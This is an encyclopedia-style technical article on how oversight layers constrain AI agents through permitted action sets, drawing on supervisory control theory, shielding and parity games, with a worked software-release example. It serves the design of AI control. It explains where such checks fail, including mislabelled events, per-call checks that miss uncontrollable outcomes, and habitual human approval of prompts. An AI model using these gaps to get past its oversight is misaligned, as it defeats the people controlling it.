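# Permitted Action Sets in the Oversight of AI Agents

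## What an oversight layer can return: one action, a verdict or a set

A permitted action set is the set of actions that an AI agent may take in a given situation. An agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing actions one after another, and many current agents run on a large language model. An oversight layer is the software or people that decide which of the agent's actions take effect. The layer can name the one action the agent must take next, or it can fix a set of acceptable actions and let the agent choose among them. Control engineers have studied such sets since the 1980s, at first for machines such as production lines, and game theorists and reinforcement-learning researchers have developed similar concepts.

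### Agents, tools and states

A language model by itself only produces text. It acts through tools, which are pieces of software that an application offers to the model. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the cycle. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model may reply with a tool call, which names a tool and supplies arguments, such as a city for a weather lookup. The application runs the call and returns the result, and the model answers or makes another call.

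Because the application runs the call, other software can intervene before the request takes effect. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, put their oversight layer at this point. They argue that a prompt instruction such as "never deploy without approval" cannot replace this layer, because an attacker can write into the same text and the model may ignore the instruction.

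To judge a call, the layer needs a record of the situation, called the state. A rule that caps the number of refunds in a session, for example, needs a running count. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, build their state from the history of events, a table of stored facts such as the caller's identity, and counters such as tokens used. A guarantee about states applies to the world only if the layer's record is accurate. In an example from Gu and Zhu, an incident freezes software releases, but the layer receives no report of it and keeps allowing releases.

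An event is controllable if the layer can block it, and the agent's own tool calls are the main case. Tool results, human decisions and incidents are uncontrollable, meaning the layer can only record them.

A policy specifies the agent's next action in each state, or a probability for each available action. A permitted-set rule gives a set P(s) of allowed actions for each state s, and a policy complies if it only picks actions from P(s). Control theorists call such a rule a supervisor. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) call it a multi-strategy in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*. If every P(s) contains exactly one action, the rule is a prescription, and only one policy complies with it.

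### A release agent

Gu and Zhu use the example of an agent that releases software. The agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, asks a person for approval and starts a rollout. The deployment infrastructure then stages the rollout without further action by the agent, so that the new version is ready but not yet live. The agent then commits, which publishes the release. An incident may freeze releases at any time, and the freeze may later lift. No release is allowed to go live during a freeze. If a freeze begins before the rollout is staged, the agent can abort, which discards the rollout. A rollout that is already staged has to wait until the freeze lifts.

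Starting, committing and aborting are controllable. The completion of staging, the incident, the end of the freeze and the reviewer's decision are not.

A rollout stops at the staged condition and needs a separate commit to go live, which gives the layer a last step it can block. If a rollout went live on its own once started, the agent could start it when no freeze was in force, an incident could then trigger a freeze, and the release would go live during the freeze without the layer being able to stop it. Finding which actions are safe in each state means working backwards from the forbidden outcome.

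### Three interfaces

When a rollout has started but is not yet staged and a freeze is in force, a layer that prescribes returns a single action, such as "abort". A layer that gives verdicts waits for the agent to propose an action, then refuses a commit or accepts an abort. A layer that publishes the permitted set gives the agent its options in advance, which are to abort or to wait for the freeze to lift.

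Researchers have names for each of these. Huang and Kumar, in *Nonblocking Directed Control of Discrete Event Systems*, call a controller that enables at most one controllable event at a time a director. The names for the other two come from work on shielding, which uses a model of the system to keep an agent's actions safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a post-shield, which receives the agent's choice and passes or changes it, and a pre-shield, which gives the agent the set of acceptable choices before it picks.

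Existing software often supports more than one interface. OpenAI's API has a setting that forces the model to call one named function and another that restricts it to a subset of its tools. The Authorization API of the OpenID Foundation (2026), a standard for checking what a user or program may do, has an evaluation function that allows or denies a single request and a search function that can list the actions it would allow. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has relied on human verdicts. By default, it asked users for approval before it ran commands or modified files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

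What counts as one action depends on how finely the layer describes actions. OpenAI's forced setting fixes which function the model calls, but the model still writes the arguments. A forced call to a refund tool is a single action if the layer distinguishes actions only by tool name, but a very large set if it also distinguishes them by amount and recipient.

### The set behind a check

An accept-or-reject check already defines a permitted set, even if nobody has written it down. For each state s, it is the set of all actions that the check would accept:

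P(s) = {a : the check accepts a in state s}.

Heck and colleagues give a version that also covers layers that replace actions. Their set contains every choice the layer would leave unchanged. Turning a set into a working check also requires a rule for handling choices outside the set. Heck and colleagues scale up the agent's probabilities for the safe actions so that they sum to one, or pick evenly among the safe actions if the agent gave them all zero probability. Other layers refuse the choice, or hide the forbidden options from the start. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) start with a function that maps each history to a set of permitted actions, and derive the shield from it.

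The equivalence holds only if the verdict depends on nothing but the recorded state and the proposed action. A reviewer whose verdicts change with fatigue, or a language model judge whose answers vary between runs, defines only a probability of acceptance for each action, not a fixed set. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by compiling each requirement into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the sequence of events and always reaches the same verdict on the same sequence. They also let the fields of a tool call take unboundedly many values, so no layer could list the whole set, and the check serves as a compact description of it.

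The width of the set and whether anyone has verified it as a whole matter more in practice than the choice between verdicts and sets. Dräger and colleagues define what verification must show. A rule is sound for a requirement only if every policy that complies with the rule meets the requirement, whatever the environment does. In their example, a robot must reach a target in at most five moves on average, while a second robot may get in its way. The rule lets the first robot set off south or east, and permits only one direction after that. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average and going east first takes 5, so the rule is sound. If the limit were four moves, the rule would be unsound because it permits the eastern route, even though the southern route would still meet the limit.

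Checks that people write one rule at a time can easily miss this. In the earlier example of the rollout that goes live on its own, a check that tests only whether a freeze is in force at the time of the call gives a defensible verdict on every call, but a release can still go live during a freeze. Checks can also fail in the opposite way, since several sensible refusals may together leave the agent with nothing to do. Cano and colleagues rule this out by definition, because they require a winning strategy to permit at least one action at every point it allows the system to reach.

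*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. The review rates most of the field's main empirical claims as very uncertain, but its finding about the reach of the guarantees depends less on measurements.

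### Reasons to permit several actions

One argument for returning a set is that an action may temporarily stop working. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz point out in *Permissive strategies* that a controller with several options can take another one during a temporary fault, while a stricter controller has to wait. For example, if the service that aborts rollouts is down, a release agent permitted to abort or wait can wait, but an agent told only to abort is stuck until the oversight layer computes a new answer. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) develops this idea for games on graphs that model a controller and its environment. Its templates each describe many winning strategies. When a move becomes unavailable, a template often yields a new strategy without solving the game again, though some changes still require a new computation.

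Permissive rules also leave room for later requirements. Bernet and colleagues observe that an overly restrictive controller may already exclude the behaviour that a later refinement needs. Suppose a company decides, after its release agent is in service, to publish only during working hours. With a permitted-set rule, the layer can remove "commit" from the set outside those hours and keep the other actions.

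If a set of permitted actions is safe as a whole, removing actions from it keeps it safe, because any policy that complies with the smaller set also complies with the larger one. But a removed action may have been the only way to finish the task, so after each removal somebody has to check again that the agent can still finish.

Another reason to return a set is that it leaves the agent more autonomy. In *Hierarchical Agent Supervision*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2018) describe supervision as a way to customise an existing agent rather than build one from scratch, and aim to constrain the agent as little as the requirements allow. In their example, an agent takes an express shipment from a warehouse to a café, and the shipment must never be delayed. One road leads to a place where bad weather or roadworks may hold it up. The supervisor cannot prevent those events, so it forbids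 that road, but further along the route it lets the agent choose freely between two others.

Letting a language-model agent choose from a set of permitted actions is useful in practice because the agent has the user's request, the code and the error messages, while the oversight layer may have only a record of approvals and freezes. With that little information, the layer can identify an unsafe commit, but it is poorly placed to determine whether waiting or aborting serves the user better. Control theorists have long divided the work this way. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) notes that engineers are meant to implement a supervisor together with a separate controller, which makes the selection.

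### Reasons to name a single action

Huang and Kumar's case for a director starts from the kind of system under control. Stating limits makes sense for systems that generate their own actions, but other systems execute commands. A vehicle waiting for a route needs a single route, so the largest set of permissible routes is of little use to it. Language-model agents mostly generate their own actions, so the argument applies more to the machinery they control than to the agents themselves.

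Huang and Kumar's other point, that an arbitrary pick from a permissive set can prevent a task from ever finishing, does apply to AI agents. Engineers who needed one action had sometimes computed a permissive set and picked from it this way, as in the control system for an antenna rotor. A rule that permits the release agent either to repeat its tests or to ask for approval is nonblocking, which means that the task can still be finished from every state the agent can reach. But an agent that always repeats the tests follows this rule and never releases anything. A prescription can instead be built to move the task towards completion, as in Huang and Kumar's method, which works backwards from the finished states and, where possible, selects an action that leads one step closer to them.

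They also prove that a nonblocking director exists exactly when a nonblocking supervisor exists, so requiring a single action never makes a solvable control problem of this kind unsolvable. It does, however, remove the alternatives that would have helped during a fault or under a later requirement.

The plainer advantage of a prescription is predictability. Anyone who knows the state can tell what the agent will do next, and an auditor can compare each logged action with the one prescribed. Under a set, an auditor can tell from the log whether the agent stayed within its limits, and Xiao and colleagues' automata can replay a recorded run to confirm it, but the log does not show why the agent preferred one permitted action to another. If a poor choice among permitted actions caused harm, the auditor has to examine the model to find out why the agent made it.

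A prescription also leaves only one policy to verify, which saves work if it makes fewer states reachable. To verify that nothing forbidden happens, a program can follow every permitted action and every uncontrollable event from the starting state and look for forbidden states. Under a prescription, it still has to follow the uncontrollable events, but it can skip the states that can no longer be reached. The saving may be large or small, and the number of compliant policies overstates it. With two permitted actions in each of ten states, 1,024 policies that choose by state alone comply, but the program doesn't need to check them one by one.

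The saving may matter more for human reviewers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that manual review can become habitual, although most of the prompts are probably for safe and routine commands. The website Hyrax, which relays Anthropic's data, adds that users reject 39% of plans, which set out what the agent intends to do before it begins. People may simply read one complete proposal more carefully than a long series of small ones. But they may also reject plans because they want a different design, not because they spotted a danger, so the figures are weak evidence that reviewing a single course of action catches more unsafe behaviour.

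## How the largest safe set is computed

An action that breaks no rule can still leave the oversight layer unable to prevent harm later. *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, 2012) gives the example of a babysitter who wants to keep a child clean. Going into the garden after rain does no damage in itself, but nobody can stop a child who is already outside from getting muddy, so the babysitter has to keep the child indoors. A safe permitted set has to leave out such actions, but it should leave out nothing else, so that the agent has as much freedom as possible.

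Supervisory control theory provides a procedure for computing such a set from a model of the system and a description of what must not happen. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that when the theory appeared in the early 1980s, computer scientists found its use of finite automata trivial and control engineers found it impractical. One anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". A third journal accepted the main paper, Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987).

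### Plants and supervisors

The theory starts from a model of everything that could happen without oversight. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) calls the modelled system the plant and treats it as a generator of event strings. The plant begins in an initial state, and each event moves it to another state. One of the paper's examples is a machine that is idle, working or down. An idle machine can start a job. A working machine can finish the job and become idle again, or it can break down. A machine that is down can be repaired, which returns it to idle. The machine can generate the string "start, finish, start, break down", but not "start, repair".

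Let Σ be the set of all events and L the set of all strings that the plant can generate. L includes every prefix, or beginning, of its strings, because the plant must generate the prefix before the rest. The modeller marks some states as finished, such as the machine's idle state, and L_m is the set of strings in L that leave the plant in a finished state. Control theorists call any set of strings a language, a term unrelated to language models.

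The modeller also divides Σ into the controllable events Σc and the uncontrollable events Σu. A control input is then a set γ of enabled events with

Σu ⊆ γ ⊆ Σ.

A control input γ blocks any event it leaves out, so it must contain all of Σu, the events that cannot be blocked. A supervisor is a function f that assigns a control input f(w) to every string w in L. After w, the next event may be any event in f(w) that is possible in the plant at that point.

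A supervisor therefore returns a set by definition. If w leads to state s, the permitted set P(s) consists of the controllable events in f(w) that are possible in s. This definition works as long as the state records everything in the history that the requirements depend on. The supervisor cannot make the agent act, so the agent may also wait.

### Controllability

Suppose that K is the language of all strings that an operator would accept. It may be impossible to build a supervisor that allows exactly K, because an uncontrollable event may turn an acceptable string into an unacceptable one. Let K̄ be the set of all prefixes of strings in K. Ramadge and Wonham call K controllable if

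K̄Σu ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

The left-hand side contains every string formed by adding one uncontrollable event to the end of a string in K̄, provided the plant can generate the result. These strings must also be in K̄, so if an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted string, the longer string must be permitted too.

In the earlier example of a rollout that goes live on its own, the requirement fails this test. Let K contain the strings in which no release goes live during a freeze. The string "start, incident" is in K̄, because the agent may still abort. But the uncontrollable event "go live" may also come next, and "start, incident, go live" is not in K̄. So K is not controllable, and no oversight layer can permit all the acceptable strings and no others.

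Ramadge and Wonham prove that, for a nonempty K within L, a supervisor that produces exactly K exists if and only if K is controllable and contains all its own prefixes. For tasks that have to reach a finished state, they prove that if K is a nonempty subset of L_m, a nonblocking supervisor whose completed strings are exactly those in K exists if and only if K is controllable and K̄ ∩ L_m = K. The second condition is needed because a supervisor that allows a long task also allows its beginning, so K has to include that beginning if it already counts as a completed task.

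### Why there is a largest safe set

If K is not controllable, the supervisor has to give up some acceptable strings. There may be many ways to do so, but for requirements of this kind, one of them keeps every string that any of the others keeps, because the union of controllable languages is also controllable.

The union of two controllable languages K1 and K2 is also controllable. To prove this, let w be a prefix of a string in the union. Then w is a prefix of a string in K1 or K2, and we can assume K1 because the argument for K2 is the same. If an uncontrollable event u can follow w in the plant, then wu is also a prefix of a string in K1, because K1 is controllable. That string is in the union too, so the union is controllable. The same argument works for any number of languages, including infinitely many.

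K contains at least one controllable language, since the empty language is trivially controllable. The union of all controllable languages contained in K is also controllable and lies within K, so it is the unique largest one, usually written K↑. A supervisor that allows exactly the behaviour in K↑ is maximally permissive, meaning it meets the requirements and allows everything that any other supervisor meeting them allows. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* uses the same argument for supervisors that can force events as well as block them.

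Suppose two teams have each written a safe rule for the same release agent, and one rule permits some actions that the other forbids. The teams can merge the rules by permitting whatever either rule permits, as long as they consult each rule only in states that rule can reach. The merged rule is still safe because it reaches only states that one of the safe rules could reach. It is also nonblocking if both original rules were, since the agent can finish from any state by following the rule that led there. Merging does not preserve some other requirements, such as those that arise when the supervisor cannot observe every event, and a largest set may then not exist.

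Ramadge and Wonham point out that a largest solution simplifies the search, because there is only one natural candidate to look for. It can also show whether a safe agent can still be useful. Suppose a company will only deploy a release agent that is free to publish an approved patch while no freeze is in force. The company can compute the largest safe behaviour and check whether it includes publishing the patch under those conditions. If it doesn't, no safe rule permits the agent to do so, and the company has to change either the requirement or the system.

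### Removing states until nothing changes

K↑ is defined as a union of possibly infinitely many languages, but this definition does not provide a way to compute it. Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, describe K↑ as the largest fixed point of an operator on languages, meaning the largest language that the operator leaves unchanged. For languages that finite automata can describe, applying the operator repeatedly, starting with K, produces K↑ after finitely many rounds.

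The procedure is easier to follow on states than on languages. Gu and Zhu present it in this form for language-model agents:

1. Remove all forbidden states.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. Repeat this until there are no more such states.
3. Remove every state from which the agent can no longer reach a finished state by passing only through states that remain.
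4. If step 3 removed anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

If the initial state is still there at the end, the permitted set in each remaining state s is

P(s) = {a : a is controllable and possible in s, and leads from s to a remaining state}.

If the procedure has removed the initial state, no safe nonblocking rule exists.

The main step is step 2, which Eclipse's *Module 3.2*, part of a course on supervisor design, describes as pushing the badness of a state backwards through uncontrollable events. A controllable event does not pass the badness on, because the supervisor can block it. Step 4 is necessary because an uncontrollable event may lead to a state from which the agent cannot finish, and such a state is as unacceptable as a forbidden one.

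To see that the result is the largest possible, take any safe nonblocking rule and let Y be the set of states it can reach. Step 1 removes nothing from Y because a safe rule reaches no forbidden state. Step 2 removes nothing because the rule cannot block uncontrollable events, so those events lead from Y only to states in Y. Step 3 removes nothing because the rule is nonblocking, so the agent can finish from every state in Y without leaving Y. The steps therefore never remove a state from Y, however often they repeat, and the computed sets permit every action that the rule permits in those states.

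The procedure always ends, because each round removes at least one state and the model has only finitely many. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* gives an upper limit of mn rounds for a plant with m states and a requirement with n states. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) reviews a version in which the number of rounds is at most the number of states in the requirement's automaton. The computation happens before the agent runs. During operation, the layer only has to look up the current state in a table, as Gu and Zhu note.

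The finished rule can be much simpler than the model behind it. In an example from Ramadge and Wonham, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms, with separate one-way doors for each animal. They must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's, but it never directs either animal where to go. The animals' positions have 25 possible combinations, yet the supervisor needs only two states. While both animals are in their starting rooms, either may leave. If the cat leaves first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the other rooms. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse into the rooms from which it can get back.

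### The release agent, worked in full

With a few simplifications, the release agent is small enough to work through by hand. Planning, testing and approval are over, and the agent only has to release the patch. The rollout is either not started or running, and releases are either open or frozen. As before, the layer cannot block an incident or the end of a freeze. The agent may start a rollout at any time and abort it any time before it goes live. The task is finished when the release goes live while releases are open, or when the agent aborts the rollout. The only forbidden state is one in which the release went live during a freeze.

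In the first case, a running rollout can go live on its own, through an uncontrollable event. Step 1 removes the forbidden state. Step 2 removes "running, frozen", because the rollout may go live from there, and then "running, open", because an incident may turn that state into "running, frozen". The two states in which no rollout has started remain after step 2, but "start" now leads only to removed states, so the layer has to block it. Step 3 removes these two states as well, because the agent can no longer finish from them. The initial state is one of them, so no safe nonblocking rule exists.

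Permitting the agent to abort makes no difference here, because the incident and the completion of the rollout may both happen before the agent's next call. The designer could add an action that hands the task to a person and count it as a way to finish. The initial state would then remain in the safe set with that action as the only permitted one, but the agent would still never release anything.

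With the staged condition and the separate commit restored, step 1 again removes the forbidden state. Step 2 now removes nothing, because only a commit leads to the forbidden state and the layer can block commits. Step 3 also removes nothing, because the agent can always finish by aborting, though it may have to start a rollout first. The procedure stops after one round and gives the sets in the last column.

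| Rollout | Releases | Permitted if a rollout goes live on its own | Permitted with a separate commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| not started | open | nothing (the agent cannot finish) | start |
| not started | frozen | nothing (the agent cannot finish) | start |
| running | open | state removed | abort |
| running | frozen | state removed | abort |
| staged | open | no such state | commit, abort |
| staged | frozen | no such state | abort |

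The agent may also wait in any of these states. The only action that the layer ever blocks is a commit during a freeze.

The largest set lets the agent start a rollout during a freeze. This is harmless under the stated requirement, because the rollout cannot go live without a commit, and the agent can abort or wait for the freeze to lift. Starting early may also save time. If the company objects for some other reason, such as the load on its servers during an incident, it has to add that as a written requirement, because the procedure blocks only what it must to meet the written requirements.

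A small change shows why the steps have to alternate. Suppose that the agent can abort a running rollout but not a staged one. The permitted set in the state "staged, frozen" is then empty, but the state survives because the freeze may lift and the agent can then commit. Now suppose also that a freeze never ends. The agent can then never finish from "staged, frozen", so step 3 removes that state even though nothing forbidden can happen there. Step 2 then removes "staged, open", because an incident may occur, and both running states, because staging may complete before the agent aborts. The layer now has to block "start", so the next pass of step 3 removes the initial state too, which makes the whole task impossible.

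Gu and Zhu reach the same conclusion about the two-step rollout with a model of the whole workflow. In their model, the agent can start a rollout only while releases are open and can abort only a running rollout during a freeze. When a started rollout goes live without a further step, they find that no safe rule, nonblocking or not, permits a deployment. With a separate publishing step, the agent can deploy, and their procedure keeps 30 of the model's 32 states, removing only the two forbidden ones.

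Their comparison of several versions of the model also shows that the result depends heavily on labelling events correctly. In one version, the deployment infrastructure makes rollouts go live automatically, but the modeller has labelled this event as controllable. The procedure then returns a rule that allows deployments and is safe in the model but useless in practice, because it relies on blocking an event that cannot be blocked. When the event is correctly labelled as uncontrollable, the procedure removes every state with a running rollout.

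Even then, there was a second error of the same kind. The procedure blocked the human reviewer from giving approvals that the agent could never use. Once Gu and Zhu labelled test outcomes and review decisions as uncontrollable too, only the six finished states were left, and no safe nonblocking rule remained. The calculation therefore also tests the system's design. It traces the failure to the uncontrollable completion of the rollout, so a better instruction to the agent or a stricter check on "start" would not have fixed it.

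### How the number of states grows

The number of rounds grows only moderately with the number of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. A combined model of p components with n states each can have n^p states. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have 5^10, or almost ten million, states. Ten copies of Gu and Zhu's 32-state release agent would have 32^10, or about 10^15, states.

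Some requirements can be enforced by keeping a count, without listing any states. Gu and Zhu consider the rule that deployments must never outnumber approvals. A single counter of unused approvals can enforce it. Each approval adds one, each deployment subtracts one, and the layer refuses a deployment when the counter is at zero. The layer therefore blocks only the deployments that the rule forbids. The method works only if the layer can block every event that lowers the count. It also does not guarantee that the agent can finish, since the count may reach zero halfway through a task.

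A more general remedy is to write a separate supervisor for each requirement and let an event happen only if all of them enable it. Ramadge and Wonham try this on a small factory in which two machines fill a buffer and a third takes parts out of it. The buffer must not overflow, and it must not be empty when the third machine needs a part. There are also rules on the order of repairs. A single supervisor for all the requirements has 96 states and 302 transitions. Four small supervisors, each with a simple task such as counting the free places in the buffer, together have the same effect.

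But separate supervisors can block each other. If one disallows the tests until the security scan has run, and another disallows the scan until the tests have passed, each is nonblocking on its own, but together they stop the agent for good. Ramadge and Wonham call two languages nonconflicting if every prefix they share is also a prefix of a complete string they share. They prove that nonblocking supervisors can be combined without blocking exactly when the languages of their completed strings are nonconflicting. The modular approach makes each rule easier to write and maintain, but the whole system may still need to be checked for conflicts, which Wonham and colleagues note can again take exponential effort.

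How hard the largest safe set is to compute depends on how closely the components are linked. Ramadge and Wonham consider the requirement that only a limited number of components may be in some critical state at once. For example, only two of ten release agents may have a rollout running. If the components share no events, and the supervisor only decides the order in which they proceed, the computing time is polynomial in the number and size of the components. They report that a single shared event rules out a polynomial-time method in general, although reasonable restrictions on shared events make one possible again. A company-wide freeze that stops all ten agents at once would be a shared event.

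Hierarchical methods first compute a supervisor for a coarse model and then fill in the details. In the delivery example of Banihashemi and colleagues, the coarse model contains routes and the detailed one contains individual roads. They prove that computing the largest permitted set over routes and then refining each permitted route separately still gives the largest permitted set over roads. This requires that the supervisor can block a route in the coarse model only if it can block the corresponding choices of road in the detailed one. Wonham and colleagues warn that the detail needed to meet this requirement may make the coarse model very large, sometimes larger than the original.

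Symbolic methods keep the full model but avoid listing its states one by one. They describe groups of states with logical formulas, which a computer can store compactly as binary decision diagrams, and carry out the removals on the formulas. According to a review by Wonham and colleagues, engineers have applied synthesis to a magnetic resonance scanner's patient-support system, whose model has more than six billion states. Wonham and colleagues found few realistic industrial applications as of 2018, which they attributed mainly to a lack of suitable software. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) describes plants and requirements as collections of automata with variables, and notes that any such collection can be regrouped into components that share neither events nor variables.

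### Agents with infinitely many states

A finite model fits a release process well, but an agent that can create files or open new accounts has no fixed number of states. De Giacomo and colleagues extend the theory to agents whose possible behaviour is given by a program in ConGolog, a language for describing actions and their effects. This program leaves some choices open, and a second program specifies which behaviour is acceptable. The researchers prove that the acceptable behaviour has a unique largest controllable part, even with infinitely many objects and therefore infinitely many states. This part may be empty, in which case the supervisor has to block the agent from the start.

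In one example, an agent repeatedly picks an object, uses it as often as it likes and discards it. If an object breaks during use, the agent has to repair it. The requirement is that no object breaks more than once before the agent discards it. Breakages are uncontrollable, meaning that the supervisor cannot block them, so any use of a repaired object might break it again. The largest permitted set therefore lets the agent freely use an object that has never broken, but after an object has been broken and repaired, the agent can only discard it.

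Removing states step by step requires a finite list of them, so De Giacomo and colleagues compute the permitted set while the agent is running. Before each controllable action, the supervisor considers every sequence of uncontrollable events that could directly follow it, and permits the action only if the specification accepts them all. A further search checks that the agent can still complete the program. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this method gives exactly the largest permitted behaviour.

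With lookahead, the computation happens at each decision instead of at the design stage. It may also have to cover sequences of any length, so it is not guaranteed to finish within a fixed time. If the number of objects is finite, the program has only finitely many configurations, and De Giacomo and colleagues suggest computing the supervisor in advance with the standard methods. For a language-model agent, a designer can often keep the model finite by recording less information in it. Gu and Zhu, for example, record only which of a few classes an email belongs to, and not its text. The computed set then cannot depend on anything in the email that the class leaves out.

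## When there is no largest safe set

The largest safe set in the previous section exists because merging safe rules gives another safe rule. But the merged rule may be unsafe if the agent must finish its task, not just remain able to, or if the oversight layer cannot see everything that happens. When merging fails, the designer has to choose between safe rules, none of which permits everything the others permit.

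### An agent that must eventually finish

For example, an agent might use a company's files to answer a question. At each step it either reads another file or writes the answer, which ends the task. The only requirement is that it eventually answers. Reading does no harm, so the layer should permit as much of it as possible.

Let Rₙ be the rule that permits up to n reads and then only the answer. If the agent always takes some permitted action and never just waits, every Rₙ meets the requirement. A largest rule would have to permit everything that any Rₙ permits. It would therefore permit another read after any number of reads, so an agent could follow it at every step and never answer. Moreover, any acceptable rule can be widened. If an agent does nothing but read, the rule must stop it after some number of files, and a wider rule that allows one more file before the answer is also acceptable.

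The ban on releases during a freeze is a safety property, which means that something bad must never happen. Any violation can be seen after finitely many steps. The requirement to answer eventually is a liveness property, which means that something good must eventually happen. No finite log can prove that an agent has violated it, because an agent that has read a million files may still answer next. A layer that blocks individual actions has to refuse at some specific step, but an agent that reads forever doesn't break the requirement at any specific step.

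### Only safety games have a largest winning strategy

Bernet and colleagues proved in 2002 that this is a general limit. They model a controller and its environment as two players on a finite graph, each choosing the next edge at their own vertices. Every vertex has a number, and the controller wins an infinite play if the smallest number that recurs infinitely often is even. These parity games can express liveness as well as safety. For the reading agent, the vertex "still working" gets the number 1, and the vertex "answered", where the play stays once it arrives, gets the number 2. An agent that reads forever keeps returning to "still working", so it loses because the smallest recurring number is 1, which is odd.

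A strategy here may permit several moves at a given point and may depend on the history, so it is a permitted-set rule. It is winning if the controller wins every play that follows it. A winning strategy is largest if it permits every play that any other winning strategy permits.

In a safety game, the controller wins by never entering a forbidden vertex, and a largest winning strategy always exists. The proof uses the removal procedure from the previous section, without the step that checks whether the agent can finish. It also removes each controller vertex whose edges all lead to removed vertices, because the controller has to make some move. Let W be the set of remaining vertices. The controller can always keep the play in W once it is there, so the strategy that permits every move that stays in W is winning. It is also the largest, because the environment can force the play into a forbidden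 vertex from any vertex outside W, and so no winning strategy permits a move out of W.

Bernet and colleagues also prove the converse, that any game with a largest winning strategy is essentially a safety game. Let W be the set of vertices from which the controller can win. If every path within W wins, the controller only needs to stay in W, and the vertices outside W are in effect forbidden.

Suppose instead that some infinite path stays in W but loses. For every finite beginning u of this path, some winning strategy permits u. It follows the path until u ends or the environment leaves the path, then switches to a strategy that wins from there. The switch works because the play is still in W and the moves before the switch don't affect which numbers recur infinitely often. A largest winning strategy would have to permit all of these beginnings. But a strategy restricts only the next move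 at each step, so if it permits every beginning of a path, it permits the whole path. This path loses, so no winning strategy is the largest. In the reading example, the losing path is endless reading, and its beginnings are the runs with n reads.

A designer might try to turn the requirement into a safety property by forbidding only the states from which the agent can no longer win. Bernet and colleagues note that this does not change who can win from each state, but the largest strategy in the new game may permit plays that lose in the original one.

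A deadline such as "answer after at most 100 reads" works better because it is a safety property, and its largest rule is R₁₀₀. The number 100 is arbitrary, but sometimes the task determines the limit. In *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016) describe a coffee machine with two recipes, one with a single grinding step followed by two brewing steps, and the other with two grinding steps followed by three brewing steps. After the first grinding step, the supervisor permits both grinding and brewing, which leaves the choice of recipe to the machine. It blocks a third grinding step because neither recipe has one.

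### Covering the simpler strategies

If there is no largest strategy, a designer can still look for one that covers many others. Bernet and colleagues call a strategy permissive if it covers every memoryless winning strategy, meaning every winning strategy whose moves depend only on the current vertex.

They use an example with three vertices, which also fits an agent that writes a text. The agent can go from drafting to reviewing either directly or through a web search. From reviewing, it can continue reviewing or return to drafting. It must search only finitely many times. One memoryless rule forbids the search and permits everything else. Another permits the search but forbids the return to drafting. Merging them would permit endless searching. If the agent starts with drafting, a rule with one bit of memory can permit everything that either rule permits, by allowing the return to drafting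 only if the agent has not searched yet. A rule that allows the return until the agent has searched five times permits even more, so the one-bit rule isn't the largest either.

For the general case, Bernet and colleagues add a counter for each odd number. The counter records how often its number has appeared since a smaller number last appeared, and its limit is the number of vertices with that odd number. When a counter is full, the next count carries over to the counter for the next smaller odd number. If there is no smaller odd number, the counters overflow and the controller loses. Avoiding an overflow is a safety requirement, so the game with counters has a largest winning strategy. This strategy includes every memoryless winning strategy, because an overflow requires the play to pass twice through the same odd vertex with no smaller number in between. A memoryless strategy that permitted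 this loop once would permit it forever, so it would not be winning.

The counters may make the game exponentially larger, but one counter value per vertex is enough to describe the resulting strategy. The computation took no longer than the best methods then known for the simpler problem of finding the vertices from which the controller can win.

This approach does not help with the reading agent, however. A rule without memory that permits one read also permits the next, so the only acceptable memoryless rule permits no reads. Bernet and colleagues mention an extension that covers all strategies with a memory of some fixed size. A memory with 101 values can count up to 100 reads, but choosing the memory size then amounts to choosing a deadline.

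*Down the Borel Hierarchy* (Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann, 2012) uses a similar limit for Muller games, in which the winner depends on exactly which set of vertices recurs infinitely often. For each set that would make the controller lose if it recurred forever, the method keeps a score of how many times the play has gone through the whole set without leaving it. Wherever the controller can win, it can do so while keeping all these scores at 2 or below. The method therefore forbids a score of 3 and computes the largest strategy that respects this limit. It would permit the reading agent exactly one read. For a game with n vertices, the method has to solve a safety game with up to (n!)³ vertices.

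### Strategy templates

The methods above all produce permitted sets that a layer can enforce step by step. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* instead describes acceptable strategies with templates, which combine three kinds of constraint on whole runs. In the formulas, □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", e is a move, H is a group of moves, and src(H) is the set of vertices where the moves in H start.

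| Constraint | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe move | The agent never makes this move. | □¬e | Never commit during a freeze. |
| Co-live move | The agent makes this move only finitely often. | ◇□¬e | Read only finitely many files. |
| Live group | If the agent is at one of the starting vertices infinitely often, it makes some move from the group infinitely often. | □◇src(H) → □◇H | An agent that keeps returning to its inbox keeps answering messages. |

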